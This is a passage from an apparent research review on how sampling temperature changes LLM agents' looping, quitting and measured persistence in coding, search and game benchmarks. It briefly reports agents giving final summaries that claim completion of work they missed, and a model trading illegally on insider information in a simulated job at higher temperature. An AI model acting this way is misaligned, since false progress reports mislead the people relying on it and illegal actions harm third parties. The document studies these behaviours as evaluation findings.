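| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4% | 16.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 22.3% | −1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 63.8% | +0.3 |
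| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% | 35.4% | +0.5 |

At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview's score dropped 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. These drops are far too large to be chance, since scores for the same setting varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.5 points. An evaluator who tested this agent only at temperature 0 would have missed more than a third of its success at the recommended setting. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration makes this model better at solving problems.

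The other two models give the argument little support. The researchers calculate that ten runs per setting can reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, so Qwen3-32B's loss of 1.6 points in R2E-Gym is uncertain, and Devstral-2 shows no significant difference. But the temperature change was also smaller for these models. Devstral-2's recommended temperature of 0.2 is already close to greedy decoding, and Qwen3-32B ran at 0.6 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 20, which removed the least likely tokens. Only DeepSWE-preview went from 1.0 to 0. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether DeepSWE-preview is unusually sensitive to temperature or whether the other two would have gained from a larger temperature increase.

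Greedy runs also varied more than the simple argument assumes. At temperature 0, the standard deviation between runs was 1.0 to 1.8 points, no smaller than at the recommended temperatures. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median token at which two runs first differed was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were 9 and 32. Greedy decoding delayed the split, but the runs still separated within about the first 1% of the trajectory.

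This accidental variety can be useful. The largest gain from repeated attempts in the experiment came at temperature 0, where Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of R2E-Gym issues with one attempt and about 60% with five. Reporting the best of several greedy runs will therefore understate what an agent can do less than reporting a single run. This doesn't show that a greedy agent recovers well within a run, because each attempt starts afresh.

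### Could DeepSWE-preview's training explain its drop?

DeepSWE-preview may do badly at temperature 0 because of how its developers trained it. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes training the model from Qwen3-32B with reinforcement learning alone. The model made eight attempts at each coding task. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if its changes passed the tests and 0 otherwise, and training increased the likelihood of attempts that did better than others in their group. If all eight attempts were identical, they would earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. The developers therefore needed varied attempts, which suggests they sampled at a temperature above 0.

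The exact training temperature is unconfirmed. Neither Together AI nor *DeepSWE Preview*, the model card from Agentica, gives it. Agentica, the team that led the work, recommends a temperature of 1 for using the model. The evaluation script in rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example*, the documentation for the training software, also sets the temperature to 1. Training at or near 1 would be consistent with both.

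A mismatch between the training and evaluation temperatures could lower success because reinforcement learning optimizes the average success of runs sampled at the training temperature, not the success of the one run that greedy decoding would produce. With greedy decoding, the agent may drift into situations that it rarely met in training, where it has learned no good response.

The comparison with Qwen3-32B supports this explanation. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview's solve rate was 10.5 points higher than Qwen3-32B's when each ran at its recommended temperature, but 3.1 points lower when both ran at temperature 0. In nano-agent, its lead shrank from 15 points to 4. Greedy decoding removed most or all of the benefit of training. If greedy decoding hurt every agent, Qwen3-32B should have lost more than it did, since the two models have the same size and architecture. But the comparison is imperfect,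 again because Qwen3-32B's recommended temperature is lower. Running Qwen3-32B at T = 1 without truncation would help separate the effect of training from that of the temperature change.

During training, the developers ignored attempts that ran out of context, steps or time, so the model learned only from attempts it chose to submit. Together AI reports that this made training more stable and that the agent took more steps per task as training went on. It also meant that training penalized wrong submissions but not attempts that looped until their budget ran out. If greedy decoding produces more loops, this training would have done nothing directly to discourage them. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the published success rates are not enough to tell whether it did.

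If the mismatch explains the drop, a temperature-0 run still understates what DeepSWE-preview can do. The agent would perform badly because it wasn't trained for those conditions, not because recovering from a setback requires randomness. The result would then apply mainly to agents with similar training.

DeepSWE-preview's developers report that it solves 42.2% of issues in R2E-Gym at T = 1, averaged over 16 runs with a limit of 100 steps. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 34.4% with the same limit. Differences in setup between research groups can evidently shift the score by about 8 points, roughly half the effect of temperature in that scaffold. Bjarnason and colleagues' comparison between temperatures is safer because they ran both settings in the same way.

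### Answers that never end

Low temperature can also stop a model from finishing a response. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open models on questions about documents placed in their context, using 172 billion tokens. Each model answered at four temperatures, with eight runs per setting. Roig treated any answer that reached the maximum output length as endless generation, in which the model repeats itself or writes on indefinitely. This method would also count answers that were merely very long.

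| Model | Context length (tokens) | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 4B | 200,000 | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 200,000 | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
| GLM 4.7 | 200,000 | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

All ten models with notable rates of endless generation had a higher rate at T = 0 than at T = 1. In eight of them, the rate fell with every increase in temperature. GLM 4.7 had the largest ratio between its rates at T = 0 and T = 1, 48 to 1, although its rate at T = 0 was still below 3%. With 32,000 tokens of context, most models had almost no endless answers at any temperature, but the problem spread at 128,000 and 200,000 tokens.

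Roig's explanation matches the argument about agents. Once a repeated phrase is the most likely continuation, greedy decoding keeps choosing it, while sampling will eventually pick something else. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) likewise describes reasoning models that keep returning to the same one or two paths under greedy decoding.

The models in the experiment only answered questions. They took no actions and met no setbacks, so the results are evidence about repetition in text, not about persistence. They may still matter for agents because an agent's context grows with every step. If an agent wrote 50 responses, each with GLM 4.7's chance of never ending, it would have a 73% chance of at least one endless response at T = 0, against about 2% at T = 1. These estimates are probably too high, since an agent has a very long context for only part of its run, and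 writing a short command is a different task from answering a question about documents. But an endless response could use up the budget while the agent was still pursuing its goal, and an evaluator who looked only at the result could mistake this for a lack of effort.

Randomness can also lower accuracy. Temperature 0 gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 of the 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware that Roig compared. Most of the differences were small. At the shortest context length, the median gap between the best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points.

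### Lower success is not the same as weaker persistence

The main objection is that most of this evidence concerns success or repetition rather than persistence. If persistence means continuing to work after a setback, the greedy agent in the worked example is more persistent than the agent at T = 1, but less successful. The greedy agent runs the same test at every turn, so it never stops and never recovers. At T = 1, the agent recovers in 69% of five-turn runs but quits in 23%.

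The potion-brewing results of Molinaro and colleagues show the same split in real models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B stayed with a goal slightly more often at temperature 0 but succeeded less often. Judging persistence by success rates would wrongly suggest that they were less persistent at temperature 0.

The coding results leave the same question open. Bjarnason and colleagues report how many issues each agent solved, but not how many setbacks it met or how its failed runs ended. An agent that repeats a command until its budget runs out and one that submits a wrong fix after ten steps both count as failures. The second agent may not have met a setback. It may not have given up either, because an agent in R2E-Gym ends its run when it decides it has resolved the issue, and it can be wrong about that. Some of DeepSWE-preview's advantage at T = 1 could come from better first attempts, with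 no change in how it responds to failure.

Breaking a loop may not be enough to reach the goal. In one of Gumaan's tests, the software prevented the model from writing any call that had already failed. Exact repeats fell from 31% of failed actions to 8%, but the agent still solved 42% of its tasks, the same share as before. The model was very small and had other weaknesses, such as often writing prose where the scaffold expected a call. A more capable agent might make better use of the steps it saves.

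Defenders of this view can reply that pursuing a goal means more than refusing to stop. People would not usually call someone determined for pressing the same broken switch a hundred times, and an agent that would have found another way at T = 1 has an ability that the greedy run does not show. This is a fair reason to say that low-temperature runs understate effective goal pursuit, but they would understate persistence in the strict sense only if the agent quit more often at low temperatures.

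Low-temperature runs can understate goal pursuit when quitting is the most likely single action but the many ways of continuing are more likely combined. With greedy decoding, the agent would always quit at the first setback, even though it would usually continue at T = 1.

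## The case that low-temperature runs overstate persistence

Low temperature suppresses actions that a model takes only some of the time, and giving up is often one of them. If an agent gives up after one setback in ten and otherwise tries again, greedy decoding will make it try again every time. At T = 1, the same agent would give up during most long series of failures. On this view, an evaluator who tests only at temperature 0 will overstate the agent's persistence, because that setting turns a preference for continuing into an absolute rule.

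The extra steps also look like effort. An agent that neither quits nor finds a new approach keeps repeating actions, and each repeat counts as another attempt when persistence is measured by steps or tool calls. Model E rarely gave up but often made the same call several times in a row, even at T = 0.7.

### A simplified model of quitting

Suppose that after each setback an agent either quits, with probability q at T = 1, or continues. Suppose also that each choice is a single token, that q is the same at every setback, and that no truncation rule applies. Temperature raises both probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them, so the probability of quitting at temperature T is

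q(T) = q^(1/T) / (q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T))

and the chance that the agent is still working after n setbacks is (1 − q(T))ⁿ. With q = 0.1, the probability of quitting at T = 0.5 is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or 0.012. If nothing else ended the run, the agent would quit on average at its 10th setback at T = 1 and at its 82nd at T = 0.5. The table shows the chance that it is still working after 20 setbacks.

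| Quitting probability at T = 1 | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 67% | 93% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 43% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 8% | 100% |
| 0.6 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |

When quitting is rare, even a moderate reduction in temperature has a large effect. But when q is 0.4, the agent almost always quits within 20 setbacks at both T = 1 and T = 0.5, and it never quits at T = 0.

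With q = 0.6, low temperature understates persistence instead. The agent's chance of getting past the first setback falls from 40% at T = 1 to 31% at T = 0.5, and the greedy agent always quits at that setback. In this model, low temperature overstates persistence only if the agent is more likely to continue than to quit.

### How often agents choose to stop

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* supports the premise that agents choose to stop less often than they continue, although stopping in its experiments meant answering from what the agent already knew rather than abandoning the task. The agents had eight actions to answer each question, with a search tool that the researchers had made to fail. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B did so on 1 of 292. Greedy decoding can't explain that figure, because the researchers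 sampled from the Qwen3 models at their recommended settings.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B did use greedy decoding. Llama-3.1-8B usually kept searching, while Qwen2.5-7B's main failure was answering too early, sometimes after a single useless result, as the simplified model does when q is above 0.5. Greedy decoding can therefore occur with either too much or too little searching, depending on the model.

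In some benchmarks, agents fail most often by stopping early. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act as advocates for patients, with up to 150 actions per case. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called the finish tool before completing the required work, and 219 reached the action limit. These proportions varied by model. All 87 incomplete runs of Gemini 3.7 Flash ended before the limit, while Inkling used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs.

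Many runs can stop early even when the chance of stopping at each step is low. Gemini 3.7 Flash took an average of 46 steps per case. If its chance of finishing had been the same at every step, that chance would have been only about 2%, and greedy decoding would have hidden it.

More plausibly, the probability of stopping stayed near zero until the agent believed it had finished, and then rose sharply. Temperature would have little effect when an agent is almost certain to continue or almost certain to stop. Of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 came from runs that had missed a required outcome. These agents were mistaken about their progress, which is different from giving up after a setback.

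The differences between models are just as wide in coding. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) asked agents to write a whole software repository and counted a call to the finish tool within 100 turns as stopping too early. Qwen3-Thinking stopped early in 49.0% of tasks, GPT-5 in 13.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 in none. GPT-5 more often had the opposite problem, and in 84.5% of tasks it did not call the tool at all. With differences this large, a change in temperature could raise measured persistence for one model and lower it for another.

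### When the chance of quitting changes during a run

An agent that learns from failure should become more likely to quit as setbacks accumulate. Suppose that q starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.04 with each setback. Half of the runs end by the fifth setback at T = 1 and by the ninth at T = 0.5. The greedy agent continues until q passes 0.5, so it quits at the 13th setback in every run. Low temperature still overstates persistence, but by a limited amount, whereas with a constant q of 0.1 the greedy agent would never quit.

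The agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* showed little sign of such learning. In the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each additional useless result lowered the probability of answering by 0.01 to 0.02. A constant q is therefore a reasonable approximation for these agents when they receive no further instructions.

Changes to the prompt had much larger effects. When the tool was failing and the researchers stated the budget, showed a counter and warned that an unanswered question counted as wrong, the same models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action. Doubling the budget from 8 to 16 actions moved those answers to the 16th action. The probability of stopping therefore depended on the number of actions left rather than on the evidence, and was low for most of the run and high at the deadline.

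Switching a model between modes could even reverse the bias. When its tool failed, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 11% of questions in normal mode and 97% in reasoning mode. If those rates reflect its choices at individual steps, lowering the temperature would make it search longer in normal mode and stop sooner in reasoning mode. The researchers did not vary the temperature, so this remains a prediction.

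### Many ways to continue

The simplified model allows only one way to continue. When there are many, quitting can be the most likely single action even if it is rare. If q is again 0.1 but continuing consists of 18 actions with a probability of 0.05 each, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of quitting to 0.18, and the chance of lasting through 20 setbacks falls from 12% to 2%.

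The general condition comes from differentiating the probability of quitting with respect to 1/T. For a small reduction in temperature from T = 1, quitting becomes less likely only if

−log₂ q > H

where H is the entropy of the agent's choice among all its options, in bits. With q = 0.1, the left side is 3.32. The entropy is 0.47 with one way to continue and 4.22 with 18 equally likely ways, so the effect of temperature reverses. An agent that is very unsure how to continue may therefore quit more often at low temperature, even if it rarely quits at T = 1.

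In Molinaro and colleagues' potion-brewing task, Centaur chose the same potion again 35% of the time at temperature 1 and 99% of the time at temperature 0. The two-option formula would predict a fall to zero, but Centaur had six potions to choose from. The other five averaged only 13% each at temperature 1, so repeating was probably its most likely single choice on most turns.

### Quitting takes more than one token

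An agent rarely quits by choosing a single token. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an evaluation of agents on research tasks, describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max worked for four turns, or about 65 seconds. It proposed a hypothesis, said it was stopping and was ready for further instructions, and ended its turn without running any experiment. The decision to stop could have formed at any of several points in its output.

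A moderate temperature has less effect when the decision to quit is spread over several tokens. Suppose that quitting requires two choices in a row, each with a probability of 0.32 at T = 1, so the overall probability of quitting is still 0.1. At T = 0.5 it falls to 0.03, compared with 0.012 for a single token, and the chance of lasting 20 setbacks is 53% instead of 78%. Under greedy decoding the agent still never quits, because continuing is the more likely option at both points.

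The simplified model shows how low-temperature runs could overstate persistence. To predict the size or even the direction of the bias for a particular agent, an evaluator would also need to know how likely quitting is at each setback, how many alternatives to quitting there are, and where in the text the agent makes the decision.

### Retries in diffusion-model agents

Qiu and colleagues provide direct evidence that repetition takes up more of a run at lower temperatures, at least in agents built on diffusion language models. When an agent repeated an action or an alternating pair of actions, they counted each complete repeat as one retry, so six identical actions in a row contain five retries and four rounds of an alternating pair contain three. They then divided the retries by the 30-step budget. An agent that spent the whole run on one action would score 97%, while one that spent it opening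 and closing a fridge would score only 47%, although it would achieve just as little.

The researchers tested two models, LLaDA and iLLaDA, on four benchmarks with three methods of choosing an action, which gave 24 comparisons. Each compared two temperatures, 0.8 and 0.9 for LLaDA or 0.9 and 1.0 for iLLaDA. The lower temperature had the higher average retry percentage in 21 of the 24. If each temperature were equally likely to have the higher percentage, the lower one would have it in at least 21 comparisons about once in 7,000 times. That figure assumes the comparisons are independent, but they share models and tasks, so they aren't fully independent.

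Agents retried more at lower temperatures, but their success did not change consistently. With the simplest method, which runs the first valid action the model writes, success was higher at the higher temperature in four of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, lower in three and the same in one. Partial progress toward the goal was higher in all eight, but by no more than 2.5 percentage points.

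An agent can even retry less and succeed less often. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the researchers had iLLaDA generate 20 candidate actions at T = 0.9 and choose among them based on the probability it assigned to each. Compared with running the first valid action, this reduced retries but also lowered the success rate from 5.5% to 0.8%.

The study supports only part of the case that low temperature overstates persistence. A run ended when the agent succeeded or used its 30 steps, so the results show that repeated actions take up more of the steps at lower temperatures, but not that agents quit less often. The study also did not test temperatures below 0.8. Diffusion models may be especially prone to this repetition because they fill in the tokens they are most confident about first, and a failed action already in the context is easy to copy.

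Weaker evidence suggests the same problem occurs at much lower temperatures. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which agents cooperate to defuse a bomb in a video game, reports that in preliminary runs, models got stuck in loops of unproductive thoughts and actions at temperatures of 0.3 or below. The benchmark uses 0.6 to avoid this. These runs were not a controlled comparison.

### A card game at T = 0 and T = 0.2

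Greedy decoding can make a preference look like a fixed rule even in tasks unrelated to quitting. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five games with hidden information. They grouped decisions in which the model had the same legal moves and position in the turn order but saw different game states. If the model made the same move throughout a group, they classified all its decisions in that group as ignoring the state.

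In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and two possible moves at each turn, OLMo-2-13B ignored the state in 100% of its decisions at T = 0 and 0% at T = 0.2. Across all models and games, the number of combinations of model, game and opponent in which the model ignored the state 100% of the time fell from 16 of 46 to 5 of 50.

OLMo's play may have changed much less than these numbers suggest, because a single different move removes a whole group from the count. Suppose a model bets with probability 0.7 and passes with probability 0.3 at T = 1, whatever card it holds. At T = 0 it always bets. At T = 0.2 it passes 1.4% of the time, so a thousand decisions will almost certainly include a pass. The share would then fall from 1 to 0, even though the model ignores its card at both temperatures.

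The models' beliefs about the hidden information, which the researchers asked for separately, barely changed. The researchers measured the distance between these beliefs and the correct ones for an opponent who plays a near-optimal strategy, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. OLMo's average distance was 0.283 at T = 0 and 0.298 at T = 0.2. Agreement between its moves and its stated beliefs rose only from 0.390 to 0.434.

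Giving the models a record of earlier hands made their play less constant in 9 of 15 combinations of model and game at T = 0, but in only 4 at T = 0.2. Kingston and colleagues conclude that part of the constant play came from greedy decoding. The prompt mattered too, since an earlier version had given OLMo shares between 0.00 and 0.37 in Kuhn poker.

The same rounding may explain a result in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026). DeepSeek V3.1's rate of illegal insider trading in a simulated job rose from 5.3% at T = 0 to 53.3% at T = 0.6. Mistral Small 3.2, which traded illegally in most runs, did so slightly less often as the temperature rose.

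### What remains after removing repetition

Defenders of low-temperature tests can reply that the fault lies in counting repeated actions as persistence. An evaluator could count only new approaches instead. The three-action example (run the test again 0.6, open another file 0.3, stop 0.1) shows how much this would help. Suppose that opening a file counts as a new approach, that nothing solves the problem, and that the run ends after 20 setbacks unless the agent stops sooner.

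| Temperature | Still working after 20 setbacks | Average actions after a setback | Repeated actions | New approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 7.9 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 16.0 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 100% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The agent looks about twice as persistent at T = 0.5 as at T = 1 when every action is counted, but the difference shrinks from 8.1 actions to 0.6 when only new approaches are counted. Most of the gap between these two temperatures therefore comes from repeated approaches, which supports the argument that low-temperature runs overstate persistence.

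The remaining difference arises because the agent is less likely to quit at the lower temperature. At any one setback, it is less likely to try something new at T = 0.5 (20%) than at T = 1 (30%), but it tries more new approaches over the whole run because it stops later and so has more chances. Excluding repeated actions cannot correct for this.

At T = 0 the correction goes too far. The agent never stops, but it scores zero, the same as an agent that gives up at the first setback. The measure would also discard sensible retries, such as repeating a download after a temporary network fault.

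The share of setbacks after which the agent quits directly measures the remaining bias. In this example, the agent quits after 10% of setbacks at T = 1, 2% at T = 0.5 and none at T = 0, regardless of how many of its other actions are repeats.

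## The case that temperature matters little in the usual range

The two previous arguments differ on the direction of the bias, but both depend on the assumption that temperature changes an agent's behaviour a good deal. A third view is that most current models behave almost the same anywhere between T = 0 and T = 1. If so, the dispute is about a small effect, and evaluators should worry more about the prompt, the tools and the amount of reasoning.

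Temperature would have little effect on an agent that was almost certain of every choice. For example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises a probability of 0.99 only to about 0.9999.

Such an agent can still look undecided on average. Suppose two agents each retry after 79% of setbacks at T = 1, and each choice is a single token. The first agent retries with probability 0.79 after every setback. The second retries with probability 0.99 after network errors, which make up four fifths of its setbacks, and with probability 0.01 after the rest.

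| Setbacks followed by a retry | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that is undecided every time | 79% | 94% | 100% |
| Agent that is almost certain every time | 79% | 80% | 80% |

Someone who knew only the average at T = 1 could not tell which agent they had, or whether temperature would matter.

### From exam questions to agents

Renze and Guven (2024) provided early support in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. They gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, multiple-choice questions in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. Each model answered every question ten times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. None showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. In the largest test, GPT-3.5 answered 1,000 questions, and chance alone would produce differences between temperatures as large as those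 observed about 40% of the time. Above T = 1, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly and reached zero at about 1.6, where its text was incoherent. Renze and Guven recommended temperature 0 for problem solving because it made results easier to reproduce without reducing accuracy.

The study excluded agents that work in several steps, and there are good reasons not to extend its result to them. A multiple-choice answer ends the task, so the model never meets a setback and has no chance to give up. The models' text became more varied as the temperature rose, but this made no difference to the score. Different wordings can lead to the same letter on a multiple-choice question, but in an agent they can become different commands.

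Small differences in the chance of quitting after a setback add up over a long run, but a test with one setback per run would need thousands of runs to tell a 1% chance from a 2% chance.

### Agents that ignore a solution

Better evidence comes from agents that act over many steps. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions where agents were likely to find them. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. The file appeared in the context of the open model gpt-oss-120b in 81% of runs, but the model then opened or ran it in only 37% of runs.

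Engländer and colleagues repeated this test at temperatures 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the rate of use stayed about the same. Reasoning mattered far more. Raising the model's reasoning setting from low to high increased the rate from 11% to 37%. This was partly because the agent found the file more often, but the rate also rose among runs that found it, from 18% to 46%. A message asking the agent to reflect when it first saw the file raised the overall rate from 37% to 53%.

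The agent reasons at length before each command, which may explain the flat result. Most of the variation in whether it uses the file may come from that reasoning, and even greedy runs can reach different decisions. If using the file were a one-token choice with a probability of 0.37 at T = 1, the probability would fall to 0.26 at T = 0.5 and to zero under greedy decoding.

The agent usually ignored the file through inattention. Engländer and colleagues had another model read the reasoning from the runs in which gpt-oss-120b saw the file but didn't use it. In half of them, the reasoning never mentioned the file, and in another 45% it mentioned the file without any plan to open it. Changing the temperature may do little to make the agent choose an option that rarely enters its reasoning.

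This experiment measures whether an agent uses unexpected information. Doing so could help it recover from a setback, but the test did not require any recovery, and the result provides no evidence about quitting. The temperature comparison also covers only one model.

### Re-testing the same candidates

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) comes closer to measuring persistence. Its agents run a simulated laboratory campaign, searching 160,000 four-letter codes for the one with the highest hidden value. Each agent gets 15 rounds of four measurements. Every reading has a random error of about 7%, so a high reading may be luck. The agent can use each measurement to test a new code or re-test an old one.

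Re-tests made up about 24% of the measurements taken by the best version of a simple scripted strategy, compared with between 75% and 94% of those taken by Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. Caution about random error explains only part of the models' re-testing. When the researchers removed the error, so that a re-test could reveal nothing new, re-tests still made up between about half and nearly all of the three models' measurements.

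Karim and Keon ran their main experiments at temperature 0, then repeated one condition at temperature 1 with the same random seeds. The table compares the effect of temperature with those of two prompt changes. One added a sentence giving the agent a role in a laboratory, and the other added a list of ten untried candidates.

| Change in re-testing (percentage points) | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.1 |
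|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0 to 1 | −0.3 | −5.5 | −1.0 |
| Laboratory role added | −6.5 | −9.8 | −2.9 |
| List of untried candidates added | −18.2 | −26.2 | −31.4 |

The comparison is approximate because the prompt in the temperature test explained measurement error, while the prompt in the other two tests did not mention it. Even so, temperature had the smallest effect in all three models. The quality of the final choice also hardly changed, moving by at most 0.07 on a scale where the best candidate scores 8.76.

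The experiment tests persistence almost directly because the agent must repeatedly decide whether to stay with what it has or try something else. Temperature was the only deliberate change. The candidates are short codes, so counts of repeats avoid the differences in wording that make counts of repeated shell commands unreliable. The program rejected about 72% of the agents' new codes as unusable. An agent could avoid those rejections and still appear busy by returning to a familiar candidate. But rejections were not the main cause of the re-testing, which stayed at 75% or more when rejections carried no penalty.

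The result concerns repetition and exploration rather than persistence. The agents had to use a fixed budget and could not quit, and a re-test usually repeats a measurement that worked, not an action that failed.

The change in Opus 4.7's re-testing rate between temperatures 0 and 1 is indistinguishable from zero, with a standard error of 0.8 points, but the changes in the other two models are unlikely to be due to chance. Both re-tested more at temperature 0, as expected if low temperature encourages repetition. Gemini 2.5 Flash's change of 5.5 points looks small only because its re-testing rate was so high. New candidates rose from about 5% of its measurements at temperature 0 to 10% at temperature 1, so it explored roughly twice as much.

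### The same average from different tasks

In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference in average success on coding tasks between greedy decoding and T = 0.6. They trained the open model Qwen3-14B to fix software issues with three kinds of reinforcement learning. The first rewarded only the final result. The second, SWE-TRACE, added feedback on intermediate steps. The third, their own method CRR, returned to an earlier point in a run, tried a different action and compared the two results. The table shows success on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, averaged over three training runs.

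| Measure | Final result only | SWE-TRACE | CRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy pass@1 | 36.4% | 39.1% | 41.7% |
| Pass@1 at T = 0.6 | 35.9% | 38.6% | 41.2% |
| Pass@8 at T = 0.6 | 53.8% | 55.6% | 57.7% |
| Pass^8 at T = 0.6 | 18.7% | 21.2% | 23.9% |

Greedy decoding was half a point better for all three methods, which is less than the typical variation between training runs. An evaluator who wanted only the average success rate could have used either setting.

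The last two rows show how much results varied between attempts at the same issue, which the average does not capture. With the first method, the agent solved 53.8% of issues at least once in eight attempts but only 18.7% every time, so it solved 35.1% in some attempts but not others. With the other two methods, this share was about a third.

An unchanged average can therefore come from different sets of solved tasks. Suppose that at T = 0.6 an agent always solves 20 tasks out of 100, solves another 40 half the time and never solves the rest, for an average of 40%. Under repeatable greedy decoding, it might solve the first 20 tasks and a fixed half of the uncertain ones, which also gives 40%. But its success rate on each of the 40 uncertain tasks would have changed from 50% to either 0% or 100%.

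Renze and Guven found that in two of GPT-3.5's ten subject exams, one in law and one in mathematics, the model's accuracy on individual questions changed significantly with temperature, but the average for each exam stayed about the same. At temperature 0, the model tended to get a question right every time or wrong every time, while at higher temperatures its answers to the same question varied between right and wrong.

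Opposite changes in persistence could cancel in the same way. If an agent quits after 30% of setbacks on half of its tasks and after 70% on the other half, its average quit rate is 50%. If it chooses between quitting and continuing with a single token, halving the temperature changes the two rates to 16% and 84%, and greedy decoding changes them to 0% and 100%. The average stays at 50%, even though the agent becomes much more persistent on some tasks and much less on others.

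*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest sign of such cancellation. Its benchmark has 96 hidden systems, such as a circuit, a cipher or an opponent in a game. The model tries different inputs, sees the outputs and then has to show that it has worked out the rule. Yin and colleagues compared temperature 0 with T = 1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, and with T = 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. They made 36 comparisons, covering easy and hard versions of six kinds of task for each model, and concluded that temperature affected performance only slightly.

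On average, temperature had little effect. For each model, the mean change across its twelve comparisons was below 2 percentage points, and the median size of the 36 changes was 3.3 points. The researchers also tested extended reasoning in a similar set of models. Switching it on raised accuracy in 33 of 36 comparisons, with a median gain of about 15 points.

Some individual changes were much larger. Accuracy changed by more than 5 points in ten of the 36 comparisons. DeepSeek V3's accuracy changed by 27.1 points on easy circuits and by 13.5 points in the opposite direction on hard games. Yin and colleagues did no statistical analysis, and some comparisons used few questions, so chance may explain many of these changes. Some of the smallest changes are just as uninformative, because models often scored at or near zero on hard ciphers, which left little room for temperature to affect accuracy.

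### Does reinforcement learning make temperature less important?

If many models are insensitive to temperature, their training may be the reason. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, which can lower the entropy of the model's choices. Suppose training raises the probability of an action at T = 1 from 0.7 to 0.99. Halving the temperature would have added 14 percentage points to that probability before training, but adds only 1 afterwards. Since developers now train most agents this way, temperature might matter less in newer models than in older ones.

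The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Li and colleagues compared alternative actions only at steps where the model's entropy exceeded a set threshold, because a nearly certain model has no realistic alternative action. The model is therefore nearly certain at some steps, but this doesn't show that training made it so. The similarity between their greedy and sampled scores also fits the explanation, but they didn't report a sampled score for the model before training, so we can't tell whether training changed its sensitivity to temperature.

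Engländer and colleagues show that training can reduce the variety of an agent's attempts. They trained copies of one model on two sets of successful runs and tested both on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. The copy trained only on AppWorld tasks solved 43.8% of tasks in one attempt and 62.0% in ten. The copy trained on a broader range of terminal tasks solved 34.7% and 64.3%. Repeated attempts therefore added 18.2 percentage points for the narrowly trained copy and 29.6 for the other. Both copies were trained to imitate successful runs, without reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning has the same effect.

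Reinforcement learning may reduce a model's sensitivity to temperature in some cases, but evaluators cannot assume that it has. DeepSWE-preview's developers trained it with reinforcement learning alone, yet it lost 11 to 15 points at temperature 0.

### What a flat result can miss

The weakness of this view is that none of the experiments supporting it reports how often agents gave up at each temperature. A flat success rate doesn't show that agents were equally persistent, because quitting can change a lot without affecting success. Suppose an agent solves 40% of its tasks with its first idea and can't solve the others however long it works. If it used its whole budget on every unsolvable task at one temperature and quit after the first setback at another, its success rate would be 40% at both.

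A flat result for one model is also weak evidence about others. Devstral-2's success rate hardly changed between its recommended temperature and 0, but those two settings were only 0.2 apart. Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) made a wider comparison, though not of agents, in *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*. They tested six models at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1, asking them to write programs that simulate mechanical systems such as pendulums and vehicles.

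Two Gemma 4 models from Google were almost unaffected by temperature. The others did worse as the temperature rose when they answered without extended reasoning. Ministral-3, a 14-billion-parameter model, fell furthest, from 54% at T = 0 to 42% at T = 1. At higher temperatures, gpt-oss-20b did worse when it reasoned little and better when it reasoned more, so even a result for one model may not hold if the amount of reasoning changes.

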